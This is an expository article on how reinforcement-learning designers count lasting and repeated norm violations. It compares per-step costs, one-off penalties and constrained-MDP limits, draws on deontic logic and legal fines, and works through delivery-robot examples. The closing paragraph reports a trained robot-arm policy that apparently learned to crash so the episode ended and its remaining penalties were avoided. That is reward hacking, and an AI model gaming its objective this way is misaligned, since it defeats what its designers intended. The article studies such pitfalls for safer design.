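# Counting lasting and repeated norm violations in reinforcement learning

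## The ways to count a violation that lasts

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Designers often also want the agent to follow norms. A norm is a rule about what the agent ought to do, which the agent can break. Some violations last a moment and others much longer, so the designer needs a way to count them.

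A delivery robot on a hospital site might have to keep out of the fire lane for its whole shift, which is a maintenance obligation (a duty to keep a condition true at every step until a deadline). The robot might also have to deliver a parcel by noon, which is an achievement obligation (a duty to make something true at least once before a deadline). If the robot parks in the fire lane for ten minutes, that could count as one violation because it drove in once, as ten if the designer checks every minute, or as six hundred if a check runs every second. A delivery at 12:20 could likewise count as one missed deadline or as twenty late minutes. The designer has to choose a counting method before training, because the agent learns from the numbers that method produces.

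### States, policies and values

Researchers usually describe the agent's task as a Markov decision process. At each time step, the environment is in some state, which might include where the robot stands, what time it is, and whether the parcel is still aboard. The agent picks an action and receives a reward (a number, possibly negative), and the environment moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the current state and the action. The state therefore has to include everything about the past that still affects the future, a requirement that *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents as the Markov property. If the state leaves out whether the robot was already in the lane a minute ago, a norm penalty built into a reward based only on state and action cannot depend on that fact.

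A policy gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state. An episode is one run of the task from start to end. In the robot example, an episode is a shift from 9:00 to 13:00, divided into 240 one-minute steps.

The value function gives the total reward that the agent can expect from a given state if it follows a given policy. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, write it as

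V^π(s) = E_π[Σ γ^t · r(s_t, a_t)], starting from s_0 = s.

Here π is the policy, r(s_t, a_t) is the reward for taking action a_t in state s_t, and E_π is the average over all the ways an episode can unfold under π. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks each reward for every step of delay. In tasks without a fixed end, a γ below 1 keeps the sum finite.

Discounting applies to costs too, so a violation already counts for less the later it happens. With γ = 0.99 per minute, ten minutes in the fire lane at the start of the shift add up to about 9.6 discounted minutes. The same ten minutes an hour later add up to about 5.2.

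### Two penalties and five limits

All the ways of counting can start from one signal, c_t, which is 1 if the robot breaks the norm at step t and 0 if it does not. Ten minutes in the lane give ten ones in a row, and an unbroken run of ones is called a stretch of violation. For the noon deadline, the designer has to choose whether the signal is 1 at every step after noon with the parcel still aboard, or only at noon.

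The simplest account is a per-step cost. The designer replaces the reward r_t with

r_t − λ·c_t,

so that every violating step costs the agent λ. Kushwaha and colleagues describe λ as a "price", and the word fits, because an agent will pay a price whenever the purchase is worth it. Suppose that cutting through the lane takes two minutes and saves the robot time worth 5 units of reward. At λ = 2 it cuts through, and at λ = 3 it goes round.

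A one-off penalty uses the same signal differently. The agent's total for the episode becomes

Σ r_t − K·max_t c_t,

which means that an episode with any violation in it loses K once, however long the violation lasts. For the parcel, the designer charges K at noon if the robot has not delivered, and charges nothing more after that.

Both penalties make the norm part of the reward. Kushwaha and colleagues object that such a weighted sum needs tuning and does not guarantee that the agent stays within any particular limit. The alternative is to leave the reward unchanged and restrict which policies the agent may use. A Markov decision process with such a restriction is called a constrained Markov decision process, and the restriction can take several forms.

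An expected budget caps the average total: E[Σ c_t] ≤ d. Over many shifts, the robot may spend an average of at most d minutes per shift in the lane. This is the usual choice in the field, and Kushwaha and colleagues assume it in their survey unless they state otherwise.

A chance constraint, P(c_t = 1 for some t) ≤ δ, allows at most a fraction δ of shifts to contain any violation. A shift with a long violation counts the same as a shift with a short one.

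A hard budget caps the total in every possible episode: P(Σ c_t ≤ B) = 1. No shift may include more than B minutes in the lane. In *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) write the constraint with such a 0/1 signal, which they call a damage indicator, and treat the budget as a tolerance to damage.

An anytime constraint applies the cap to the running total: P(for all k, the sum of c_t up to step k ≤ B) = 1. The count so far may not exceed B at any point in any shift. McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, introduce it with the example of a vehicle's fuel tank. Fuel burned is the cost, the tank's capacity is the budget, and a refuelling stop is a negative cost. They note that "a car cannot run on expected or future gas", so the cap has to hold at every step.

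For the fire lane, the anytime constraint and the hard budget are equivalent. A count of zeros and ones never goes down, so if the final total is within B, every earlier total was too. The two constraints differ only when costs can be negative. Suppose the designer subtracts one minute from the total for every five minutes of good driving and sets B = 10. Under a hard budget, the robot could then park in the lane for half an hour and drive well for the next hour and forty minutes to bring the total back down to 10. An anytime constraint would forbid this because the total exceeds 10 while the robot is parked.

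Last, a state-wise constraint limits the cost at each step separately, requiring c_t ≤ ξ for every t. If the signal is 0 or 1 and ξ is below 1, this bans every violation, just as a hard budget of zero does. The constraint is more useful when the cost can take values in between. Kushwaha and colleagues give the examples of the torque on a robot's joints and the altitude of a drone, where exceeding the limit even once can wreck the machine. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023) write in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* that state-wise constraints are among the most common in real applications and among the hardest to meet.

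### Seven formulations in one survey

Researchers have written these limits in many notations, so it can be hard to tell when two papers are solving the same problem. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) sorted the literature into seven formulations in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They give each step a cost between 0 and 1, which includes the 0/1 signal as a special case. "Almost surely" means with probability 1.

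| Formulation | Limit | What it restricts for the fire lane |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cumulative | E[Σ γ^t·c_t] ≤ ξ | Average discounted minutes in the lane per shift |
| State constraint | E[Σ γ^t·1(s_t is unsafe)] ≤ ξ | The same, with the lane on a list of unsafe states |
| Joint chance constraint | P(s_t is unsafe for some t) ≤ ξ | Share of shifts with any time in the lane |
| Expected instantaneous, varying threshold | E[c_t] ≤ ξ_t for every t | Share of shifts in which the robot is in the lane at, say, 10:15 |
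| Almost surely cumulative | P(Σ γ^t·c_t ≤ ξ) = 1 | Discounted minutes in the lane in every shift |
| Almost surely instantaneous, fixed threshold | P(c_t ≤ ξ) = 1 for every t | Any minute in the lane |
| Almost surely instantaneous, varying threshold | P(c_t ≤ ξ_t) = 1 for every t | Any minute in the lane while the norm is in force |

Some of these formulations overlap. The state constraint is the expected cumulative constraint with a 0/1 cost, as Wachi and colleagues point out. The two almost surely instantaneous formulations differ only in whether the threshold may change over time. Their example of a changing threshold is a speed limit that varies along the road. A changing threshold can also switch a maintenance obligation on and off. With a 0/1 signal, the designer sets the threshold to 0 from the trigger to the deadline, which forbids the lane, and to 1 at all other times, which permits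 everything.

Another two pairs differ only in averaging. The expected cumulative and almost surely cumulative constraints cap the same discounted sum, one on average and the other in every episode. The expected instantaneous constraint stands in the same relation to the almost surely instantaneous one with a varying threshold. That leaves three quantities on which a designer can put a limit: the total over the episode, the occurrence of any violation at all, and the cost of each single step. (Wachi and colleagues also prove which formulations can stand in for which, a matter for the theorems further on.)

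The discount factor in the cumulative rows makes later violations count less. Under the almost surely cumulative constraint with γ = 0.99 and a budget of 6, the robot may park in the lane for ten minutes if it waits an hour first, because the discounted cost of those minutes is only 5.2. A designer who wants to cap actual minutes has to leave the discount out of the cost, as Castellano and colleagues do, and as McMahan and Zhu do in their main formulation.

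The list omits the anytime constraint, but this matters little because that constraint is equivalent to the cap on the final total when costs are never negative. It also omits the two penalties, because the survey covers limits and not changes to the reward.

### The unit, the sum and the treatment of chance

Each of these formulas involves three choices that are often hard to see in the notation. One is the unit to count. The sum Σ c_t counts steps, so the result depends on the length of a step. If an engineer shortens the robot's step from a minute to a second and leaves λ unchanged, the penalty for ten minutes in the lane becomes sixty times as large. The chance constraint and the one-off penalty count episodes, so step length hardly affects them.

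Between the step and the episode lies the stretch. The number of stretches in an episode is

Σ c_t·(1 − c_{t−1}), with c = 0 before the first step,

because the product is 1 only at a step where a violation begins. Ten minutes of parking make one stretch, and ten separate one-minute incursions make ten. The plain sum is ten in both cases, and both count as one bad episode, so neither a per-step cost nor a one-off penalty separates a robot that parks from a robot that keeps darting in and out. To charge by the stretch, the designer must add to the state whether the robot was in violation one step earlier. None of the seven formulations has the stretch built in, though several of them accept a cost that the designer charges only on entry.

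A cost on entry is easy to misread. Kushwaha and colleagues note that if the cost is 1 on entering a failure state and 0 otherwise, the expected total is "essentially" the discounted probability of failure. That holds for a crash or a patient's death, which happens once and ends the episode. But a robot that leaves the fire lane and drives back in incurs the cost twice, so the expected total is the average number of stretches in the lane, which can be well above 1.

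The designer also chooses an aggregation over time, which combines the steps of an episode into one number. A sum grows with the length of the violation. A maximum gives the cost of the worst single step. "Any" records only whether there was a violation. For a 0/1 signal, the maximum and "any" are the same number, and the average of max_t c_t over episodes is the probability in the chance constraint. With a graded cost, the two differ. If the cost is the distance by which the robot sticks out over the line, an hour at ten centimetres has a much smaller maximum but a larger sum than a minute at two metres.

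*State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2023) uses the maximum cost in an episode. If the maximum is below the threshold, every cost is, so limiting it enforces a state-wise constraint. But the paper's training method controls the maximum only on average. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) criticises such methods because individual episodes can be bad even when the average is good, and it aims to keep the maximum within bounds with high probability.

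A designer can also divide the sum by the length of the episode. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) lists this mean among the standard constraints. It measures the share of time in violation, so ten minutes in the fire lane count half as much on a shift twice as long. That seems fine for a norm about noise but odd for one about a fire lane.

The remaining choice is how to treat chance, which can lead to different judgments of two robots with the same average violation. The daily trespasser spends exactly one minute in the lane on every shift. The occasional parker keeps out on nine shifts in ten and parks there for ten minutes on the tenth. Both average one minute per shift, so both pass under an expected budget of one minute. Under a chance constraint of 20 percent, the occasional parker passes because it enters the lane on only 10 percent of shifts,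 while the daily trespasser fails because it enters on all of them. Under a hard budget of five minutes, the daily trespasser passes because it never exceeds one minute, and the occasional parker fails because it sometimes reaches ten. Under a state-wise ban, both fail. With an undiscounted per-step cost, their average penalties are equal, while with a one-off penalty the daily trespasser's average is ten times as large.

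Each robot blocks the lane for the same share of the time, so the two are about equally bad if the concern is how often a fire engine finds it blocked. But the engine might have to wait longer for the robot that parks occasionally, which makes that robot clearly worse when waiting time matters. A hard budget comes closer to capturing this than an average does.

McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, compares three of the accounts, which all start from the same costs along each possible history of an episode but combine them differently. An expected budget weights each history's total cost by its probability and sums the results. A hard budget takes the largest total over all histories that have any chance of happening. An anytime constraint takes the largest running total at any moment in any of those histories. The hard budget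 and the anytime constraint ignore how likely each of these histories is, so one with a chance of one in a million counts as much as the most likely one.

Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez give a constraint that falls between the chance constraint and the hard budget. It has the form P(Σ c_t > η) ≤ ε, which caps the share of episodes whose total exceeds η. Setting η to zero gives the chance constraint, and setting ε to zero gives the hard budget. With η at five minutes and ε at 5 percent, the daily trespasser passes and the occasional parker fails. Kushwaha and colleagues add limits on the conditional value-at-risk, which is the average cost over the worst few percent of episodes. Wachi and colleagues use a coarser division that groups the chance constraint with the expectations, which makes sense because a probability is the average of a 0/1 variable. They expect the almost-sure formulations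 to give more safety and usually less reward.

Most of these distinctions disappear when the tolerance is zero. An average of zero violating steps, a zero probability of any violation, a hard budget of zero and a state-wise ban all admit the same policies, those that never break the norm. McMahan and Zhu note part of this when they describe avoiding dangerous states as a special case of both anytime and expectation constraints. The choice among the limits therefore matters only if the designer will accept some violation. The two penalties differ from the limits because, at any finite λ or K, a large enough reward can still outweigh the penalty for a violation.

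## What deontic logic and law say about counting

A designer choosing whether to count steps, stretches or episodes can start from the norm itself. Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, prohibition and permission. Logicians who add time to it must specify exactly when someone has broken a rule, and the signal c_t should be 1 at those moments. Law and contracts also attach consequences to violations, so they require a further decision, such as whether to impose a fine for each day or a single fine for the whole violation.

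### Duties at a moment, over a period and by a deadline

*Characterising Deadlines in Temporal Modal Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Hulstijn and colleagues, 2007) classifies norms with deadlines by four features: whether the norm obliges or permits, whether its condition must hold throughout or only once, whether an explicit sanction follows a violation, and whether the duty continues after the deadline. The paper rejects seven of the sixteen combinations as senseless. Two of the seven are maintenance obligations (those whose condition must hold throughout) that continue after their deadline, one with a sanction and one without. They are rejected because a maintenance obligation, by definition, ends at its deadline.

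Their maintenance example is a bank customer who must keep a positive balance for 30 days after opening an account. The rule for detecting violations applies to each instant separately, so there is a violation at every time t when the customer is under the obligation and the balance is not positive. In their worked case, the customer opens the account on day 0 and is overdrawn from day 20 to day 30, which gives eleven violations, one per day.

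Their example of an achievement obligation is a customer's duty to pay an invoice within 30 days. The rule applies only once, on day 31, and produces a violation if the customer still owes the payment. A customer who pays on day 40 therefore has one violation, the same as a customer who never pays.

For the delivery robot, this would mean a 1 for every minute in the fire lane and a single 1 at noon if the parcel is late. It would not determine how long a step should be, because Governatori and colleagues take the series of instants as given.

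In one of their examples, a customer may be overdrawn for at most 30 consecutive days, and the period starts on a day when the balance is negative after being positive the day before. This is the same test as c_t·(1 − c_{t−1}), which marks the start of a stretch. A customer who gets back into credit for a single day before the limit can therefore start a fresh period.

*Tackling Temporal Deontic Challenges with Equilibrium Logic* (Soldà, Cabalar and colleagues, 2025) lists another type, the punctual obligation, which the agent must fulfil as soon as it arises. *A Real-Time Semantics for Norms with Deadlines* (Hindriks and van Riemsdijk, 2013) defines much the same obligation by setting the time allowed for an achievement obligation to zero. Its example is a hotel employee who must make sure the entrance is unlocked whenever a guest is standing at it. An agent can break a punctual obligation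 only once each time it arises, so the number of violations depends on how often it arises.

It can be hard to say how many duties a norm creates. Suppose that people must leave a building within 10 minutes if the alarm rings, and the alarm is still ringing a minute later. If every moment of ringing created a new duty, either the deadline would keep moving or a person who stayed inside would break a series of duties. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk say that the first application of the norm should block later ones. They treat a repeated loudspeaker announcement differently. If the order to leave within 10 minutes is repeated two minutes later, the deadline arguably moves by two minutes, and the new duty cancels the old one. In both cases, a person who stays inside breaks one duty.

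The robot's designer can have the same problem with a rule such as "if a parcel is aboard, deliver it within 30 minutes". The parcel is aboard at every step of the trip, so the rule can create a new duty at each step. The designer has to block the repeated duties or tie the duty to loading, which happens once.

### What is left of a duty after a violation

If the robot misses the noon deadline, it may or may not still have to deliver. Governatori and colleagues contrast an invoice, which the customer must still pay after the deadline, with a wedding cake, which is of no use to the guests once the party is over. Hashmi, Governatori and Wynn (2016) built an abstract formal framework for regulatory compliance in *Normative requirements for regulatory compliance*. Research in this field calls a duty perdurant if it remains in force after it is violated. A duty can stop being perdurant. According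 to *Evaluation of Compliance Rule Languages for Modelling Regulatory Compliance Requirements*, this happens to the duty to pay for an online purchase if the buyer has to return the goods.

The form of a deadline doesn't show whether the duty persists after it. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk keep a list of the norms whose duties end at the deadline and let all other duties persist. For the robot, the answer would depend on what is in the parcel. If it holds a drug that the ward will need all afternoon, the duty persists, and it makes sense to ask how late the robot is. If it holds a sandwich for a patient who leaves at noon, the duty ends when the patient leaves, so there is no lateness to measure.

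Perdurance lets a designer count late minutes but does not require it. The duty to pay the invoice stays open until the customer pays, yet Governatori and colleagues record only one violation, on day 31. A designer could do the same, or could set c_t to 1 for every late minute.

A maintenance obligation can either lapse or stay in force when it is violated before its deadline. Suppose the robot has spent one minute in the fire lane and has three hours left in its shift. If the duty lapsed at the first violation, the robot could stay there for the rest of the shift without doing anything further wrong, which is surely not what a fire-lane rule means. Soldà and colleagues deliberately keep the duty in force after the first violation, unlike an earlier logic they cite.

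Early performance can also make the count wrong. Some systems store a duty as only an action and a deadline. Akinkunmi and Babalola (2018), in *Knowledge Representation for High-Level Norms and Violation Inference in Logic Programming*, point out that an action from before the duty began can then discharge it by accident, unless someone deletes the old record. For example, yesterday's delivery would count as today's. Early performance should count for some duties, though, such as paying a bill. The designer has to decide for each norm whether it counts, and the state has to include the record of past actions needed to apply that decision.

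### From a single flag to dated violations

The logician Alan Ross Anderson proposed to define obligation in terms of violation. In the usual notation, his reduction is

O(p) = □(¬p → V),

where □ means "necessarily" and V stands for a violation, or for the sanction that it brings. It is obligatory that p if failing to bring about p necessarily leads to V. Likewise, p is forbidden if p necessarily leads to V. The attraction is that obligation no longer needs a logic of its own, since one extra symbol does the work.

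But a symbol like V is either true or false of a given state of the world, and it can't be true twice. Mellema and Dignum (2022), in *Linking sanctions to norms in practice*, explain that the early versions therefore could not represent repeated violations. A later version attached a number to V to show which norm was violated, which distinguishes a parking offence from a littering offence but not one littering offence from another. Another version dealt with deadlines but could not handle rent. Its definition ruled out any violation once the agent had performed the required action, so a tenant who had paid once could miss every later payment without violating the norm.

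Mellema and Dignum add dates to statements about violations. Their basic expression means that agent a violated norm i at time t_v by doing φ, which has counted as a violation since time t_b. Two violations of the same norm by the same agent are now distinct if they happened at different times. Once such a statement is true, it stays true for the rest of the run, since the past doesn't change. A violation is new if t_v is the current time.

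For failures to act, they use a tally. At each deadline, they record a new violation if the number of deadlines so far exceeds the number of performances plus the number of violations already recorded. Suppose a tenant pays for May and misses June. Two deadlines have passed and there is only one payment, so there is a new violation. If the tenant also misses July, there are three deadlines but only one payment and one recorded violation, so there is another violation. Early performance counts, so a tenant who pays twice before the May deadline has no violation in June. They admit that the method has an odd side effect: a tenant is not obliged to pay the June rent until the May rent is paid or the May deadline has passed.

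Dates alone do not determine how many violations occurred. In their example of a plaza where littering is forbidden, a person who throws a can commits a violation under two descriptions, "throwing a can" and "littering". Counting every true statement of violation therefore counts the throw twice, while counting distinct combinations of norm, agent and date counts it once. Because each date is a time step, a robot that parks in the fire lane for ten one-minute steps can still be counted as committing ten violations.

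Akinkunmi and Babalola identify a violation by the norm and the situation in which it happened. They consider a ban on parking in a certain place from the start of rain until 15 minutes after it stops. If each shower is one situation, a driver who stays parked there throughout two showers breaks the norm twice, however long the showers last. This is close to counting by the stretch, except that the weather sets the boundaries. A driver who leaves and returns during one shower parks there for two stretches but commits only one violation, because both fall in the same situation.

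### Why compliance is harder to count

Anderson defined duties through violation, which suits counting because a violation can occur at a particular time. In *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni, the obligation O(p|q) means that p is obligatory when q is true. A single state violates it if q is true there and p is not. Compliance is a property of the whole path, the sequence of states that the agent passes through, and a path complies if it contains no violating state. Violating states can therefore be counted within a path, such as ten violating minutes in one shift, while compliance is judged once for the whole path.

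This affects what an agent learns. Neufeld and colleagues express compliance with such an obligation as G(q → p), meaning "always, if q then p", in linear temporal logic, a standard language for describing sequences of states. The usual training method they describe looks for a policy with the highest probability of satisfying the formula. A shift with one minute in the lane fails the formula just as a shift with two hours does. Like a chance constraint, this objective therefore depends only on whether an episode contains any violations.

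The contrast is less sharp if one divides the duty into steps. Soldà and colleagues let an agent fulfil or violate a maintenance obligation at each step, so one could count compliant minutes too. A 240-minute shift with ten minutes in the lane would have 230 of them. That figure may be useful for monitoring, but a designer who knows the length of the shift can already calculate it from the count of ten.

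They do warn against attaching an obligation to a whole statement about time, such as "deliver by noon". That statement logically implies "deliver by one o'clock", "deliver by two o'clock" and so on indefinitely. If an obligation extends to everything its content implies, one delivery at 11:40 fulfils countless duties that nobody imposed. They say that the same problem arises with violations, and that it makes it impossible to count either obligations or violations.

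Their logic, called deoTEL, avoids this by keeping each obligation about a plain fact at a single step. A device called a repeater then carries a rule from one step to the next until a stopping condition occurs or another norm cancels it. For a fact l and a deadline δ, the two main types are

maintenance: Rep_{δ}(O l),

achievement: Rep_{δ, l}((δ ∨ l) → O l).

The maintenance repeater creates a new punctual obligation at every step until the deadline. If l is "the robot is out of the fire lane", a robot that spends ten minutes in the lane violates ten obligations, and the eleventh minute brings another regardless of what happened before. The achievement repeater creates only one punctual obligation, and so one entry on the record, when the robot delivers the parcel or when noon comes, whichever is first. If the robot delivers at 11:40, it fulfils the obligation at that step. If noon comes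 first, it violates the obligation then.

The achievement repeater stops at the deadline, so a duty to still deliver afterwards requires a separate norm. DeoTEL thus gives exact counts of steps and missed deadlines, but has no ready-made template for measuring how late something is. Soldà and colleagues tested DeoTEL on standard puzzles about norms and time, and left its implementation to future work.

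### When an agent can make up for a violation

Legal rules often specify what someone must do after breaking them. Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, argues that logicians have largely neglected this feature of norms. His example is a fictional privacy act, based on Australian law, that forbids a company to collect personal information without a court order. A company that has done so can make up for it by destroying the information before looking at it. He calls a company that does this "weakly compliant". Its conduct is legal, but less ideal than if it had never collected the information.

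The act also forbids the company to collect medical information unless it has permission to collect personal information. Suppose the company collects both without a court order and then destroys the personal information unread. Destroying it compensates for the first violation but does not make the collection of personal information permitted. The medical collection therefore remains a violation, and the act provides no way to compensate for it.

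A penalty in the reward function doesn't capture this distinction. Once the agent has lost λ for a violation, its total reward is the same as if it had lost λ through a permitted action. If the difference matters, as it does under the privacy act, the designer has to record it in the state and write rules that depend on it.

Compensation raises its own counting problem, since someone has to decide how many violations one remedy covers. Governatori tries out an operator in linear temporal logic for "φ, or else ψ as compensation". It is true of a path if φ always holds, or if φ fails at some moment and ψ holds at that moment or later. One compensating act is enough to satisfy this, however many violations there were. A company could collect data illegally a hundred times and destroy one batch. (Governatori's own conclusion is that this logic is a poor fit for real norms, though his argument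 concerns permissions and not this point.)

Mellema and Dignum count repairs, treating a violation as repaired only if the agent has performed at least as many repairs since that violation as there were unrepaired violations up to that point. For example, a person who drops three cans has to pick up three. Mellema and Dignum can also add a second norm under which the litterer owes a fine only after leaving the plaza without picking up the can, and each new can triggers that norm again.

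Soldà and colleagues give a deoTEL example in which a person who breaks quarantine must pay a fine by the end of the month. The quarantine rule is a maintenance obligation, so ten days outside count as ten violations. Each violation triggers the same duty to pay, and a single payment after the tenth day discharges it. Someone who pays on the third day and stays outside owes a second fine, so paying late oddly costs less. A designer who wanted ten fines would have to label each day's fine separately.

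### The unit of a penalty

The number of violations therefore does not always determine the size of the penalty. In Governatori and colleagues' bank examples, two maintenance rules record violations in the same way but attach different consequences to them.

| Norm | When there is a violation | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Pay an invoice within 30 days | Once, on day 31 | One fine, and the customer must still pay the invoice |
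| Deliver a cake before the wedding | Once, at the wedding | The customer need not pay |
| Keep a positive balance for 30 days | On every overdrawn day | The bank blocks the account from the first such day |
| Be overdrawn for at most 30 days in a row | On every further overdrawn day | The customer owes interest for each such day |

The blocked account works like a one-off penalty, and the interest works like a per-step penalty. A legislator writing a fine into a statute has the same choice. Suppose a town fines drivers 100 for parking in a fire lane. If the fine is per day, a driver who leaves a car there for a week pays 700, and one who parks there three times in one afternoon pays 100. If the fine is per occasion, the first driver pays 100 and the second pays 300. A per-day fine treats the blocked lane as the wrong, while a per-occasion fine treats each decision to park as the wrong. The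 word "violation" could mean either, so the statute has to name the unit or leave it to a court.

A general argument for penalties that grow is that a fixed penalty, once incurred, does nothing to deter further wrongdoing. Economists call deterrence of each further step marginal deterrence. A driver who faces a fine of 100 per occasion has a reason not to park in the lane, but once the car is there, the fine gives no reason to move it before the end of the week. The same is true of a robot under a one-off penalty K, as the calculations for maintenance obligations show. This matters most when an agent gets into violation by accident or because the first minute was worth the penalty, since even a penalty high enough to deter almost everyone gives an agent already in violation no reason to stop.

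A flat penalty can still be right when the first breach does all the harm, because there is no further harm to deter. Suppose a robot must not enter an operating theatre during surgery because it would contaminate the room. If one second of exposure ruins the sterile field, the staff have to start again whether the robot leaves at once or stays for ten minutes. A per-minute penalty would punish these equally harmful visits very differently, and the short visit might receive almost no penalty. The wedding cake is similar, since a baker who turns up three hours after the party lets the couple down no more than one who turns up an hour after it.

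I think this reply covers fewer norms than it first seems to, because harm that is complete in one respect can still grow in another. If the robot leaks a patient's file, nobody can make that file secret again, but leaking a second patient's file does new harm. A fixed penalty should therefore apply once per patient rather than once per episode. If it applied once per episode, a robot that had leaked one file would lose nothing more by leaking the rest.

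When the total penalty is capped, a penalty that grows over time has to start lower, so it deters the first violation less. Suppose a court may fine a driver at most 1,000 for illegal parking. A fine of 1,000 on the first day deters most people from parking but leaves nothing to add on the second day. A fine of 100 a day can keep growing for ten days, but a driver who gains 300 from the first day will park. A reward function has no statutory maximum, so a designer can combine the two by setting a penalty of K on entry plus λ for each step, which totals K + λn for a violation lasting n steps.

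The choice of unit thus depends on what the norm protects. The fire lane norm protects access for fire engines, which the robot blocks for as long as it stays, so the time in the lane has to count. The operating theatre norm protects a sterile room, so the first entry is what counts. Logic can make either choice precise, and a well-drafted statute can state it explicitly.

Neither deontic logic nor law can be used to predict how a learner will respond to the resulting counts. Under the bank's first balance rule, a customer who is overdrawn from day 20 to day 30 has eleven recorded violations. The account is already blocked by day 21, so getting back into credit brings no relief. If the bank charged interest for those days instead, the record would be the same, but each day back in credit would save the customer money. Agents trained under the two rules would therefore face different incentives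 despite identical lists of violations. Their responses would also depend on the discount factor and on what they could gain by staying in violation.

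## Calculations for maintenance obligations

Small examples are enough to show how an agent responds to each way of counting violations. The three examples here concern the delivery robot's duty to keep out of the fire lane. Their numbers are invented, and none of the arithmetic comes from a published paper. They assume that the robot has finished learning and does whatever gives it the highest total.

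### Which steps the agent violates

Suppose the duty lasts six steps. The robot gets 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 and 2 units of reward for driving in the lane at steps 1 to 6, and none for keeping out. It knows these rewards in advance, and they are not discounted.

| Account | Steps in the lane | Gain | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-step cost of 2.5 | 1, 3, 5 | 12 | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| Hard budget of two steps | 3, 5 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
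| One-off penalty of 10 | 1 to 6 | 16 | 10 | 6 |
| One-off penalty of 17 | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under a per-step cost, the robot can judge each step separately. It enters the lane whenever the gain is above 2.5, so if every step of a long shift were worth 3, it would spend the whole shift there. Under a hard budget, it has to compare the steps with each other. It turns down a gain of 3 at step 1 because gains of 4 and 5 are coming.

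Under a one-off penalty, only the total matters. No single step is worth the penalty of 10, but all six together are worth 16. Steps after the first add no further penalty, so the robot takes even the two steps worth 1.

The penalty needed to keep the robot out altogether therefore depends on the account. A per-step penalty has to exceed 5, the largest single gain, while a one-off penalty has to exceed 16, the sum of the gains. If the same six gains occurred 40 times in a 240-step shift, a per-step penalty just above 5 would still be enough, but the one-off penalty would have to exceed 640.

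A per-step cost of 3.5 would lead to the same choices as the hard budget, steps 3 and 5, because each step in the lane uses the same amount of budget. The test cases of McMahan and Zhu are harder. At each step, the agent can do nothing or take a random gain with a random cost. Choosing the best set of gains under a cap on total cost is the knapsack problem.

For example, suppose the robot may spend four minutes in the lane and has three possible shortcuts. One takes three minutes and gains 6, and each of the other two takes two minutes and gains 3.6. The best choice within the budget is the two short ones, for a total gain of 7.2. No penalty per minute produces that choice, because the long shortcut gains 2 per minute and the short ones only 1.8. If the penalty is between 1.8 and 2, only the long shortcut is worth taking. If it is below 1.8, all three are worth taking, which uses seven minutes.

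### Short violations every time or long ones now and then

The second example is a more extreme version of the daily trespasser and the occasional parker. Policy A spends one step in the lane in every episode. Policy B spends 20 steps in the lane in 5 percent of episodes and stays out of it in the rest. B's average is 0.05 × 20 = 1 step per episode, the same as A's.

As before, the accounts differ on which policies are acceptable. Both policies satisfy an expected budget of 1, only B satisfies a chance constraint of 5 percent, and only A satisfies a hard budget of 1.

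A designer who replaces the expected budget with the chance constraint to be more cautious could therefore end up with B instead of A. The chance constraint would still accept B if its 20 steps became 200.

The average number of violating steps per episode is the share of episodes with a violation multiplied by the average number of violating steps in those episodes. Each of those episodes has at least one violating step, so the share can never be larger than the average count per episode. Wachi and colleagues use this inequality to replace a chance constraint with a budget on the expected count. A designer who wants violations in at most 5 percent of episodes can set a budget of 0.05 expected violating steps per episode.

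The replacement is safe but can be very strict when violations last. Policy B meets the 5 percent limit, yet its average of 1 violating step per episode is 20 times the new budget of 0.05. If its violations still lasted 20 steps, it could have them in at most 0.25 percent of episodes to meet that budget.

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, found trained agents that behave like policy B. They tested agents for 100 episodes each on simulated tasks with an average-cost budget of 25 per episode. On a navigation task called PointPush1, their own method averaged a cost of 20, which is within the budget, but the worst tenth of episodes averaged 204. Those episodes account for almost the whole average, since a tenth of 204 is about 20. (The agents had also barely learned the task, with a return close to zero.) Tetteh and Fleming also plotted how costs built up in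 single episodes. In the highest-cost navigation episodes, violations occurred over much of the episode, so they were lasting or repeated rather than single accidents.

### Whether to stop

In the third example, the robot is already in the lane, and ten steps of the duty remain. Leaving now incurs a penalty of 15, perhaps because the robot has to abandon a delivery. Each further step in the lane incurs a penalty of 2.

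Without discounting, staying costs 10 × 2 = 20, so the robot leaves. With γ = 0.9, staying costs

2·(1 + 0.9 + … + 0.9^9) = 2·(1 − 0.9^10)/(1 − 0.9) ≈ 13.03,

which is less than 15, so it stays. Under a one-off penalty that it has already incurred, staying costs nothing more and the robot has no reason to leave. This is the lack of marginal deterrence that the flat parking fine also showed.

Even without discounting, the incentive to leave shrinks as the end of the duty approaches. With eight steps left, the total penalty for staying is 16, and the robot leaves. With seven left, the penalty is 14, and the robot waits for the duty to end. To make the robot leave with one step left, the designer would have to set the per-step penalty above 15.

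Some published reward functions do give the agent a reason to end a violation. *Aeolus Ocean* (2023), a simulator for training uncrewed ships, subtracts 0.25 from a ship's reward for every step it remains in collision with land or another vessel. A ship that stays in collision can lose 375 over an episode, compared with a reward of 3 for reaching a waypoint. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) subtracts 0.2 from a robot arm's reward for each step inside a pillar, on top of 0.05 for every step. Counting only these two penalties, going round the pillar gives a higher return only if the detour adds fewer than four steps for each step it saves inside.

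The arm's episode continues after a collision. In early runs where a collision ended the episode, a policy trained without the paper's additional safety term came to collide every time, possibly because crashing let the arm avoid the penalties for the remaining steps in a way the designer had not intended.

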